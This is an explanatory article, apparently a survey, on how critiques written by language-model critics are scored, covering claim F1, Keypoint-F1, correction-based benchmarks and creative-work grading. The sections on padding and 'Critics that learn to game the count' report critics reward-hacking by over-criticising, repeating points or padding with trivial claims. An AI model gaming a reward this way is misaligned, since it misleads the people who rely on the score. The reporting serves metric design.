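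The more independent test compared revised answers. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once with each of the two model-written critiques, and then GPT-4 and human judges separately compared the revisions. Sun and colleagues report that the critique with the higher F1 led to significantly better revisions, and that choosing by precision or recall alone worked less well. This is better evidence than the correlations because the judges were comparing answers and didn't need to accept MetaCritique's idea of a good critique. It is still fairly thin, because GPT-4 wrote every revision and there were only 100 pairs, which leaves a margin of about ten percentage points on any win rate near 50%.

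### What "precision" means in later versions

Three papers from 2026 use related scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *EnGRICH* use them to train critics, and *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test a critic that also rewrites answers. All three papers use the term "precision", but not all for the same measure.

| Source of the score | Who supplies the reference points | What raises precision |
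|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 | Claims that are true |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | People | Claims that people also made |
| *EnGRICH* | A model trained on human critiques | Getting listed points right when the critique mentions them |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-5 | Statements similar to GPT-5's |

If a critic finds a real flaw that the reference doesn't mention, its precision holds steady or rises under the first definition, usually falls under the second and fourth, and stays the same under the third. If the critic invents a flaw, its precision falls under every definition except the third, which doesn't penalize inventions outside the list. When a paper reports only "precision" or "F1" without saying how it was defined, readers can't tell how these cases affected the score.

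### Claim F1 as a training reward

Before using claim F1 to train a critic, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared it with asking a model directly whether a critique was right. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 36 of the labels when it judged the critiques directly and 45 when it calculated their F1 against the main arguments in human critiques. GPT-5-mini matched 24 and 42, respectively. The comparison favours F1 because the direct judge didn't see the human critiques, but it also shows their practical value, since GPT-5-mini matched more labels with them than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger grader, did without them.

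The critic's reward is 0 if it picks the wrong answer from a pair. If it picks the right one, the reward is 1, plus a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. GPT-5-mini does the counting for F1 during training. For examples without a human critique, a second model, updated continually during the critic's training, predicts the bonus.

The claim reward improved verdicts modestly. For the 7-billion-parameter critic, it raised the average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but the seven scores don't average to that.) The critiques themselves changed more. The critic trained with the claim reward used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, than a critic trained on verdicts alone. When the researchers used each critic to train a chatbot, four judge models preferred the chatbot trained by the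 claim-rewarded critic in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%.

*EnGRICH* later reran this method and found almost no benefit for verdicts. The method's average was 0.3 points higher than that of verdict-only training on one base model and 0.2 points lower on another. This result isn't conclusive, because the rerun trained on about a third as many human critiques and came from researchers with a rival method. But it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the amount of human data.

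### EnGRICH's Keypoint-F1

To keep more detail from the human critiques than a single number would, *EnGRICH* trains one model to read a question and two answers and write a checklist of one to five keypoints that a good critique should make. A second model labels each keypoint "match", "missing" or "incorrect" based on the critique being scored. Suppose the keypoint is that answer B gets a multiplication wrong and the product should be 2,508. The label is "match" if the critique gives the correct product, "missing" if it only calls B less detailed or covers just part of the keypoint, and "incorrect" if it praises B's calculation.

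If m, u and e are the numbers of matching, missing and incorrect keypoints, then

precision = m / (m + e), recall = m / (m + u + e), and

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If a critique matches three of the five keypoints on a checklist, omits one and gets one wrong, its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its Keypoint-F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Omitting the keypoint it got wrong would have raised its Keypoint-F1 to 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. A critic therefore scores higher by omitting a point than by getting it wrong, but MetaCritique's recall alone would not reward it for doing so.

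Half of the Keypoint-F1 score is added to the reward for a correct verdict. The labels are also used when all eight of a critic's attempts at a question reach the wrong verdict. Those attempts all get the same reward, so the critic sees the labels for one of them and tries again.

To find out what the claim reward contributed, the researchers removed it and kept everything else.

| Critic | Average on seven benchmarks | Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques | F1 against human critiques |
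|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, full method | 69.2% | 28.1% | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no Keypoint-F1 reward | 66.9% | 34.2% | 14.5 |
| Gemma3-12B, full method | 70.3% | 17.1% | 19.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, no Keypoint-F1 reward | 68.2% | 25.8% | 15.0 |

The reward improved both the verdicts and the reasons. Stopping the checklist-writer from learning during the critic's training hurt the verdicts even more, lowering the averages to 66.2% and 66.7%. So a good checklist is probably more important than the formula.

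That continued learning makes the score depend on verdicts again, though. Most of the training examples have no human critique, and for these the checklist-writer gets more reward when its checklist gives higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. It could learn to list points that tend to accompany correct verdicts, whether or not they are the reasons for them.

The F1 scores in the last column are less bad than they look on a scale of 0 to 100, because F1 penalises every claim that the human critics didn't make. If a critique makes ten claims and the human critics made four, its F1 can't exceed 8/14, or 57 out of 100, even if it covers all four.

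The most convincing result comes from IFEval, a test that measures whether a model follows checkable instructions and doesn't involve scoring claims. The researchers used the Gemma critics to train a small chatbot, which scored 84.8% on IFEval before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only critic and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH's. A critic that had only learned to do well on claim counts would be unlikely to produce that improvement.

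### Similar wording and useful advice

Du and colleagues train their model, CriticGen, to score an answer, give a reason, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. To grade the reasons and suggestions, they split each into "semantic units" and compare every unit with those in GPT-5's version. They calculate precision by finding each CriticGen unit's highest similarity to any GPT-5 unit, then averaging these values. Recall is calculated the same way, but starting from GPT-5's units.

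CriticGen's largest version, with 9 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.76 for reasons and 0.79 for suggestions, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for the same model before training. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because CriticGen learned from more than a million examples written by GPT-5 and the test measures resemblance to GPT-5.

Higher F1 scores are only weakly linked to better answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of CriticGen had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.73 and improved 73.2% of answers, as judged by GPT-5. Ministral-3-14B scored only 0.61 and 0.56 but improved 73.8%. Qwen2.5-32B scored lower still on both, yet it made answers worse least often. These two models are larger and may simply be better at rewriting, so their results don't prove that their advice was good. Still, F1 would be little help in choosing which of the three models repairs answers best.

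### One vague claim, many matches

Another drawback of taking the best match for each unit is that one unit can be the best match for several others. Suppose GPT-5 lists three specific errors, and a critic writes only "the reasoning contains mistakes", which has a similarity of 0.5 to each error. Recall, precision and F1 are then all 0.5. If the critic's statement could match only one error, as in rationale consistency, F1 would be 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 3), or 0.25.

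MetaCritique is less vulnerable to vague critiques, because a vague statement doesn't logically imply a specific one. Its weakness is vague claims in the reference critique. In the example about Kevin and Nick, GPT-4 credited the critique with two reference claims, one of which was that the model should interpret the question correctly before answering. That advice fits almost any wrong answer, and the critique didn't identify the answer as wrong.

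Allowing each claim to match only once can be unfair to a critic that combines two of the reference's points in one good sentence, because its score then depends on whether the splitter separates them.

### How the splitting changes the score

How the splitter divides text into claims can change which critique scores higher, even when the critiques themselves stay the same. In the pens example, a splitter might divide "4 × 2 should be 8" into two claims: the second step contains an error, and 4 × 2 is 8. If it does this to the reference as well, critique C has two true claims out of three and covers two of the four reference claims, so its F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Critique B still has one true claim out of two but now covers only one of the four reference claims, so its F1 falls to 0.33.

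The examples in Sun and colleagues' splitting prompt encourage this kind of variation. One critique argues that sunlight is the right answer to a question about the oldest heat source on Earth. The prompt splits it into six claims. Four of them, that sunlight may be produced in the sun, doesn't stay there, comes to Earth and is on Earth, make up a single step in the argument. Even if the critique had been wrong about the answer, those four claims would have given it a precision of at least 4/6.

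A critic can exploit this by padding. If critique B also repeated three facts from the question (a pack holds 3 pens, a pack costs £2 and the customer wants 12 pens), its precision would rise from 1/2 to 4/5 and its F1 from 0.40 to 0.47, putting it ahead of C.

### Trivial and fatal flaws

Padding raises a critique's score because every claim has the same weight. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* addresses this by having GPT-5-mini count only arguments strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake or a harmful statement, that error becomes the only reference point.

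In the 49-critique test, this raised the number of correct labels from 42 to 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 38 to 42 for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. With so few critiques, differences of three or four could be due to chance.

The fatal-error rule can also deny the bonus to a critic who finds the fatal error. Suppose the critic names it and adds two more arguments that the grader considers decisive. Recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5, so the critic doesn't get it, even if the other two arguments are also correct. Weighting the claims also brings back some of the subjectivity that splitting them was meant to remove, because deciding what counts as fatal or decisive takes more judgement than deciding whether a claim is true.

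### Critics that learn to game the count

A critic is much more likely to exploit these weaknesses in training than in testing, because it gets thousands of chances to find whatever raises the score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* initially used recall as the reward, and the critic learned to produce too many criticisms. Its reward went up while its benchmark results went down. CriticGPT's longer critiques involved the same trade-off, although in this case nobody had asked for more length.

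Switching to F1 should have stopped this, since every unmatched claim lowers precision. It worked for a while, but in longer runs the critic began repeating the same criticism. The claim reward rose, the verdicts got worse and the critiques became very long. Repetition wouldn't raise the score if matches were counted correctly, so the grader was presumably counting the repeats as separate matches. The researchers changed the grader's prompt to check for repetition first and give a score of 0 if it finds any.

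Both this method and *EnGRICH* withhold the claim bonus when the verdict is wrong. Removing that condition from the first method lowered its accuracy, and the similarity to human critiques stalled or fell late in training.

Repeating a point doesn't raise Keypoint-F1, because each keypoint can match only once. The metric doesn't penalize invented faults outside the checklist, but EnGRICH's critiques ended up about as long as those of the other trained critics, so there is no sign that the critic exploited this in its single pass through the data. The paper still warns that its scoring can't rule out reward hacking. Anyone who trains a critic this way for longer should track false claims outside the checklist separately, much as the CriticGPT researchers had people look for invented bugs.

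## Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

In correction-based scoring, a model called the reviser uses the critique to rewrite the answer, and a program checks the new version against an answer key. The score is objective and, unlike a verdict score, depends on the critique's explanation.

In the pens example, a reviser that follows critique A replaces 6 with 8 and gets £8, which passes. A reviser that follows critique B changes the number of packs to 3, works out 3 × 2 = 6 and keeps the wrong price. The outcome for critique C is harder to predict because the critique contradicts itself, but most revisers would probably act on "4 × 2 should be 8" and pass. Verdict scoring gives a worse result because it passes B and fails C.

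This method assumes that the reviser follows the critique. But any current model can multiply 4 by 2, so in practice all three critiques would probably lead to £8 and get full marks.

Making a critique longer shouldn't raise its score unless the reviser can use the extra text. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) compares critics of web pages. For the critic it proposes, revised pages scored an average of 38.5 after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest, but the pattern was weaker or inconsistent for critics trained with other objectives. The experiment didn't control length, so it can't show that the extra text caused the higher scores.

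### RealCritic

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic on this method after their human study of verdicts. The benchmark has 2,093 answers to questions from eight reasoning tests, five in mathematics and three multiple-choice. Almost exactly half the answers are right. They preferred wrong answers from strong models because these give the critic more reasoning to examine, and right answers from weak models because these often contain shaky steps.

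The critic checks an answer step by step, gives a verdict and writes the correction itself. In self-critique it reviews its own answer, and in cross-critique one of the stored answers. In repeated critique, it is then asked whether it is sure and told to analyse everything again. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the eight tests.

| Model | Solving the question directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
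|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Only o1-mini improved under self-critique, by 3.3 points, while the others lost between 1.8 and 5.1. The task-by-task results weaken Tang and colleagues' claim that this clearly separates reasoning models from older ones.

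o1-mini's biggest gains were on College Math, where it went from 20.1% to 44.1%, and on ARC, a school science test, where it went from 68.1% to 87.5%. The other five models had scored 40% to 46% and 87% to 94% on these tests at the first attempt, so o1-mini only caught up with them. It is hard to believe that it found school science so much harder than they did. Perhaps the checking program couldn't read many of its first answers, and the stricter format of the critique prompt fixed that. On the remaining six tests, o1-mini lost 2.9 points on average, and the other models lost between 2.1 and 6.7.

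The other models' losses are also concentrated in GPQA and MMLU-STEM, two multiple-choice tests with a lot of science. Every model got worse on both, and Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM. Without those two tests, the five older models' average changes range from −2.4 to +0.2. Tang and colleagues attribute the losses on these tests to the specialised subject matter. The prompt may also have contributed, since it introduces the question as "a math problem".

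Repeating the critique mostly didn't help. Three of the six models got steadily worse over the rounds, while o1-mini kept its lead.

### Newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard questions from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Each model had five turns, including its first answer.

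| Model | First answer | Turn 5, no feedback | Turn 5, told which items it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

When the strongest models of 2025 reviewed their own answers, they no longer made them worse, but they improved them very little. They could fix faults that were pointed out to them. The last column overstates this ability, though, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 75.8% when it saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed, so much of its difficulty was apparently in knowing the grading criteria.

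### The reviser may solve the problem afresh

Leaving every stored answer in RealCritic unchanged would score 50%. All six models beat this under cross-critique, but four of them did better when they solved the same questions directly. Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored 67.6% by itself and 58.7% when it started from somebody else's answer. Beating the 50% baseline doesn't by itself show that a model's critiques are useful, because the model could ignore the answer under review, solve the question and present its own solution as a correction.

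Tang and colleagues knew about this shortcut and had another model look for critics that solved the question before criticising the answer, or that found an error and then avoided correcting it. In a manual check of 100 critiques, 98% followed the required format. But a critic that follows the format can still work out the right answer first and then look for the step where the two solutions differ. Human reviewers do this too, and it can produce a good critique, but the score then depends heavily on the critic's ability to solve the problem.

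The basic control is to have the same reviser rewrite the same answer without a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) did this with deliberately damaged answers. A large model fixed the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without, while a small one managed 77.9% and 42.7%. The feedback added 9 points for the large model and 35 for the small one, but the large model had much less room to improve. A fairer measure is the share of failures that the feedback removed:

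(success with feedback − success without) / (100 − success without).

This gives 68% for the large model and 61% for the small one, so the feedback was about equally useful to both.

A stricter control replaces the critique with a generic message. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." If a critique leads to no better corrections than this message, its explanation added nothing beyond the verdict that the answer is wrong.

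Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can lead to many corrections. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on wrong answers. Llama-4-Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA when told only that its answer was wrong, and 96.5% with detailed feedback. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that is repeatedly told it is wrong has few left to try.

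The baseline also has to match the procedure. *EnGRICH* tests its critics by having two fixed models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-14B, revise answers to mathematics, coding and chat questions. But the full procedure also samples several answers and selects among them, while the baseline is a single direct answer, so some of any gain could come from having more answers to choose from.

### A weak reviser may waste a good critique

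In CriticEval, Lan and colleagues measured how much different kinds of feedback help by having models revise answers with reference critiques, with critiques the models had written themselves, and with no critique.

| Feedback | Mathematics and code: revisions that passed | Other tasks: GPT-4's mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference critiques | 43.66% | 7.12 |
| The model's own | 13.01% | 5.48 |
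| None | 14.44% | 5.16 |

On mathematics and code, the models did slightly worse with their own critiques than with nothing.

Every model received the same reference critiques, but the pass rates of their corrections ranged from 21.00% for Llama2-7B to 69.67% for GPT-4-turbo. Scoring the critiques by Llama2-7B's corrections would make them look poor. To compare critics fairly, researchers therefore need to give all their critiques to the same reviser. In RealCritic, each critic writes its own corrections, so the scores can't distinguish a critic that finds errors but repairs them badly from one that misses them.

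Results from one fixed reviser may not carry over to another. Llama2-70B's revisions passed less often than InternLM2-20B's with the reference critiques (42.34% against 50.50%), but more often with the critiques InternLM2-20B had written (12.47% against 10.33%). Using two or three revisers would show whether the ranking of the critics holds.

A model can fail to correct its text even when the feedback is perfect. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models writing tasks with rules a program can check, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft, the program reported every rule the text still broke. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B in only 17.4%.

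Models differ even when they revise the same drafts, so bad first drafts don't explain the differences. When two models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B, a larger model, 15.8%. For rules this simple, the best current models correctly apply almost all the feedback they get, so they make better revisers for testing critics. They are also the most likely to fix an answer without help, so it is more important to compare their results with revisions made without a critique.

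A failed correction is only weak evidence against a critique, because a model can fail to use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answers and wrote detailed feedback. o4-mini then classified the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the model not using clear and accurate feedback. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it attributed about 30% to problems with the feedback itself.

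### The critique may simply state the answer

A critique that read only "the pens cost £8" would score as well as critique A without showing where the mistake was. Researchers can control for this by hiding the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, a program replaces the final answer with "[masked]" wherever the feedback states it in full, but leaves the intermediate steps unchanged. Critique A would become "wrong: 4 × 2 is [masked]", which still points to the faulty step, while the other would be useless.

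The method in *Recovering Reliable Supervision* removes more. For one of its comparisons, the critic deletes any listed error whose feedback contains the correct answer, unless the answer also appears in the solution under review. This rule would delete all of critique A, even though 8 is the right result of the step that the critique corrects. Neither method catches every hint. For example, a critique of a four-option multiple-choice answer can reveal the correct option without mentioning it, by ruling out the other three.

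Feedback that gives away the answer can change a study's findings. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compares kinds of feedback by how well human learners revise their answers. When the researchers excluded such feedback, two of five differences between kinds were no longer statistically significant, although the best kind stayed the same.

CriticEval does not control for critiques that give away the solution. Its reference critiques raised the pass rate by 29 points compared with no feedback, but some of that gain may come from revealed solutions, since GPT-4-turbo had the correct answers when it drafted the critiques.

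How much a leak matters depends on where the critic got the answer. A customer would find the £8 figure useful if the critic worked it out itself, but if the critic copied it from an answer key, its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a question without one.

### Right and wrong answers need separate scores

A critique of a right answer can't improve it, but it can persuade the reviser to spoil it. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, k the share of those that stay right, and f the share of wrong answers that the reviser fixes. Then

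accuracy after revision = a × k + (1 − a) × f.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a weak critic with k = 0.7 and f = 0.15. If 10% of the answers are right at the start, this critic raises accuracy to 20.5%. If 80% are right, the same critic lowers it to 59%. The formula breaks even when

a = f / (1 − k + f),

which is 33% for the weak critic. Their strong critic, with k = 0.9 and f = 0.3, breaks even at 75%. Real values of k and f would change with the difficulty of the questions, but the formula shows why a drop after self-critique doesn't prove that a model is an unusually bad critic. A model that is usually right has more to lose.

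Xie and colleagues also trained a critic of code and tested it with a fixed reviser, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The reviser solved 7.88% of a set of competition problems on its first attempt. The middle columns are percentages of all the programs.

| Critic | Verdicts: average F1 | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Passed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
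| Trained on example critiques | 68.6 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Then trained on corrections | 69.1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

The first two critics have the same final pass rate, but the second led the reviser to fix many more wrong programs and break many more right ones. Before revision, 7.88% of the programs were right, and the reviser broke 38% of those (3.03 percentage points) after reading the second critic's critiques. The verdict scores did not track the pass rate. They rose by 7 points in the first stage of training, when the pass rate did not change, and barely changed in the second, when the pass rate rose by 3.4 points.

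Separate scores can also reverse a ranking. On RealCritic's mixed answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Math (58.7%) beat Qwen2.5-72B (57.2%) and Llama-3.1-70B (55.8%). On another set containing only wrong answers, Llama-3.1-70B came first (41.5%), followed by Qwen2.5-72B (39.7%) and Qwen2.5-72B-Math (37.5%). If the wrong answers in the two sets were equally hard, Qwen2.5-72B-Math left about 80% of the right answers correct and Llama-3.1-70B about 70%. Llama's lower overall score would then come from changing right answers to wrong ones, and it would be the better choice for work already known to be wrong.

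Training on a single combined score can push a critic towards one of these faults. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic whenever the revised answer was right. The critic became too cautious and encouraged the reviser to leave answers alone. They then tried a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one. That critic fixed more answers but didn't get better at protecting right ones. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. They avoided the problem by training the critic on verdicts first, then keeping a reward for verdicts when they added one for corrections.

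### Helping people pick the right program

For a critic meant to help human reviewers, the equivalent test is whether people make better decisions with its critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried this with hard competitive programming problems. Contractors saw two programs for the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a model's critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct program and couldn't run the code.

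Results improved slightly with the critiques, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and could be due to chance. This is compatible with the finding that people write more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help, because listing more problems in a program is a different task from deciding which of two programs works. But it weakens the assumption, which McAleese and colleagues make in most of the paper, that catching more bugs leads to better judgements.

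The critic was an early version without the later search method, and it had only one attempt at each critique. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a working solution to problems this difficult. They suspect that this imbalance in computation explains the result, since the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing programs. People's accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a more capable critic would have plenty of room to help.

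## Critiques of work that has no answer key

Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to works for mathematics and code because a program can check the result. No program can settle whether a revised story is better or a chorus is dull, so a grader has to judge critiques of such work. Graders often disagree, and low agreement can mean different things depending on why they disagree.

### Error, missing expertise and taste

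Graders can disagree because one made a mistake, one knows something the other doesn't, or they want different things from the work. One translation item from Lan and colleagues shows all three. The English sentence says that the first rush of the rebels "carried" the entrenchments of Speen Hill, which in military language means captured them. In the Chinese version quoted in GPT-4's marking, the rebels rush past and take the fortifications with them. A grader who doesn't know this sense of "carried" could accept that translation, however carefully they read.

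In the corrected version, the rebels capture the fortifications. GPT-4 gave it 8 out of 10 and rated its meaning the same as the reference's. But the correction begins with "the first group of rebels", while the reference describes the rebels' first wave of attack. GPT-4 had the reference in its prompt, so rating the meanings the same looks like a plain error. The correction also keeps "Speen Hill" in English letters, while the reference uses Chinese characters, but good translators could differ over that.

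Graders can disagree about a critique because some made errors, some lack expertise, or their tastes differ. Errors tend to disappear when someone points them out. If the cause is expertise, experts will mostly agree with each other and differ from everyone else. Differences of taste remain even when experts have the same facts and have discussed their disagreement. A study that collects one round of marks from one kind of grader can't separate these causes.

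### Agreement by task

CriticEval's results by task show where models and people agree. The two middle columns of the table are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all the models tested. The last column is the score GPT-4 gave to GPT-4-turbo's critiques.

| Task | Rating answers | Rating critiques | GPT-4's mark for its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 31.14 | −2.93 | 7.88 |
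| Chat | 20.60 | 1.80 | 8.54 |
| Question answering | 30.75 | 13.50 | 8.24 |
| Summaries | 28.93 | 0.54 | 7.86 |
| Avoiding harm | 25.04 | 2.71 | 7.94 |
| Mathematics in words | 22.56 | 19.63 | 7.76 |
| Mathematics as a program | 27.80 | 22.73 | 7.74 |
| Code with results | 13.38 | 25.50 | 7.48 |
| Code without results | 10.37 | 24.38 | 7.12 |

The third column gives the averages mentioned earlier, 3.12 for the first five tasks and 23.06 for the last four. Each of the first five has only 60 test critiques, so a single model's correlation would have to be about 25 to pass the usual significance test. Question answering doesn't really belong with the other four, because its questions come from datasets with answer keys. The other four average 0.53, which is almost no agreement.

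When models rate answers instead of critiques, however, they agree with people more on the first five tasks (27.29) than on mathematics and code (18.53), so they aren't worse at open-ended work in general.

Lan and colleagues conclude that models grade critiques of mathematics and code more reliably than critiques of other work. This may be partly because the guidelines for human raters cover only correctness for mathematics and code, but list several qualities for chat without weighting them. The spread of the human ratings may also matter, since a narrow spread lowers the correlation between model and human ratings. A critique of code usually either finds the bug or misses it, which spreads the ratings out, while many critiques of chat answers are middling.

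These averages don't show whether GPT-4 had the same weakness. Its figures by task, in the last column, are the marks it gave its own work. The highest is for chat, where the average model's grading was almost unrelated to people's.

GPT-4-turbo's overall correlation for rating critiques, 62.90, may also overstate how well it grades them. The nine averages in the third column have a mean of 12.0, but the models' average correlation over all critiques together is 22.97. Most likely, the combined figure is higher because a grader can raise it by knowing that critiques of code are usually worse than critiques of chat. So the average model of early 2024 was indeed weakest where no program could replace it, but it is unclear whether the same was true of GPT-4.

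### What a grader can still check

Suppose a critic writes this about a short story: "The last paragraph switches from first person to third, although the brief asked for first person throughout, and this spoils the ending." A grader can check whether the switch happens and whether the brief forbids it, and mark those two claims right or wrong. Whether the switch spoils the ending is a matter of taste, so the grader can record that claim as an opinion.

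Real critics often identify a feature correctly but wrongly call it a fault. Hu and colleagues describe models that criticise a painter's intentional soft edges and texture as blur or noise, as if the painting were a photograph.

More of the judgement can be checked when the work has a stated purpose. AesCanvas includes 301 questions about whether an image suits a stated use. One is about a painting of two people fishing from a tilting boat in rough water, proposed for a poster about teamwork. Several models rejected it because the scene looks dangerous. According to the expert answer, the danger makes the cooperation more striking, so these models described the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about using it for that poster.

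For 100 of these questions, two people checked whether each model's answer was right, whether it named the decisive detail in the image, and whether it connected that detail to the intended use. They accepted equivalent reasoning in different words.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65 | 55 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 42 | 31 |
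| ArtQuant | 27 | 0 |
| ArtiMuse | 21 | 3 |

ArtQuant sometimes answered only "yes", so its score of zero partly reflects missing explanations. ArtiMuse, another model specialised in judging images, explained every answer, but its reasons were nearly always wrong.

Editing the image is another way to check the reason a model gives for its verdict. Hu and colleagues edited 36 unsuitable images to make them suitable. For a picture proposed for a Chinese Mid-Autumn Festival poster, they replaced Japanese-style clothes and tea things with Chinese ones. GPT-5.2 correctly changed its verdict on 13 of the 36 pairs and changed it the wrong way on 2. Some models' explanations were wrong regardless of the reader's taste, because they repeated the well-known story behind a picture after the edit had removed the detail that supported it.

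These checks work partly because the researchers left out contested cases. They drafted 1,060 questions and kept 301, each of which had to have a single defensible answer. They dropped one about an old road-safety poster because a modern campaign could reasonably reject its sensational style. But an employer could just as reasonably want a calmer picture for the teamwork poster, so deciding which questions had one answer also took judgement.

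### Two people and Claude Opus 5

In the comparison between people and Claude Opus 5 described earlier, Hu and colleagues used four fixed criteria instead of an answer key: visible evidence, specificity, standards that suit the medium, and usefulness. The two people independently marked each critique yes or no on each criterion, and its score was 1 plus the number of yeses. Hu and colleagues gave Claude no reference critique.

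For the five critics' average scores, the correlation between people and Claude is 0.98 by Pearson's formula and 0.9 by Spearman's, but most of that comes from the wide gap between the two general models and the three specialised ones. The published comparison uses only averages, so it doesn't show how often Claude agreed with people about a single critique, or how often the two people agreed with each other. (The paper's "97% raw agreement" is from a separate check of 1,000 training examples. It is the share in which none of five reviewers reported a serious problem.)

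Withholding the reference was sensible. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, ranks the same five critics in nearly the reverse order of their human scores (Spearman correlation −0.8), though the BLEU scores come from a larger set of images. The critic trained on AesCanvas had the highest BLEU score, 12.23, and a human score of 2.5, while GPT-5.2 had a BLEU score of 2.84 and a human score of 3.9. Two good critiques of a painting may make different points, which is also why claim recall works badly for creative tasks.

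Fixed criteria can make graders more consistent even when their priorities differ. Suppose two graders agree that a critique is accurate and specific, but that its standards don't suit the medium and its analysis isn't useful. Asked for one overall mark, a grader who cares most about accuracy might give it 4 and the other might give it 2. If the score instead starts at 1 and rises by a point for each criterion met, both graders give it 3. This formula weights every criterion equally, which is debatable, since a critique that invented its evidence but met the other three criteria would get 4 out of 5.

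Here a yes meant only that the critique was strong compared with the other four. People answered yes about 52% of the time, but a relative scale would produce roughly that share whether the critiques were all excellent or all poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 4.1 therefore means that people rated its critiques above the others, which doesn't establish that they were good.

A list of criteria also leaves things out. None of the four covers whether the critique missed the most important thing about the picture. Some criteria also favor one kind of answer. CriticEval's guidelines for chat, for example, lower the rating of answers that are too brief and lack detail. Annotators who follow them will agree more, but a user in a hurry may not want the extra detail.

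### Three experts for each song

In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge each critique by itself. Their model takes a complete song and writes a critique under five headings: coherence, memorability, the naturalness of the singer's breathing and phrasing, clarity of structure, and overall musicality. It then uses the critique to help predict a score from 1 to 5 for each heading. There is no heading for originality or the meaning of the lyrics.

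The researchers picked 100 test songs at random, and three music experts from a group of six independently reviewed the critique of each. They accepted or rejected it mainly on whether its claims were accurate and supported by the music, but also considered its depth, clarity and coverage of the five headings. All three experts accepted 82 critiques, two accepted 14, and only one accepted the remaining 4. By majority vote, 96% passed, with a 95% interval of 90% to 98%.

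Reviewers cast 300 votes, of which 278 (93%) were to accept. These votes are good evidence that experts found most of the critiques acceptable, but they are little help in identifying the worse ones, because the results would have looked much the same if reviewers had rejected the other 7% at random.

| Experts who accepted | Actual critiques | Expected from random rejections |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 82 | 80 |
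| Two | 14 | 19 |
| One | 4 | 1.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Two reviewers of the same critique agreed 88% of the time, but they would have agreed 86% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is only 0.12. Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every vote is the same, and 22 rejections are too few to show a clear pattern. Still, the high pass rate doesn't show that reviewers agreed on quality.

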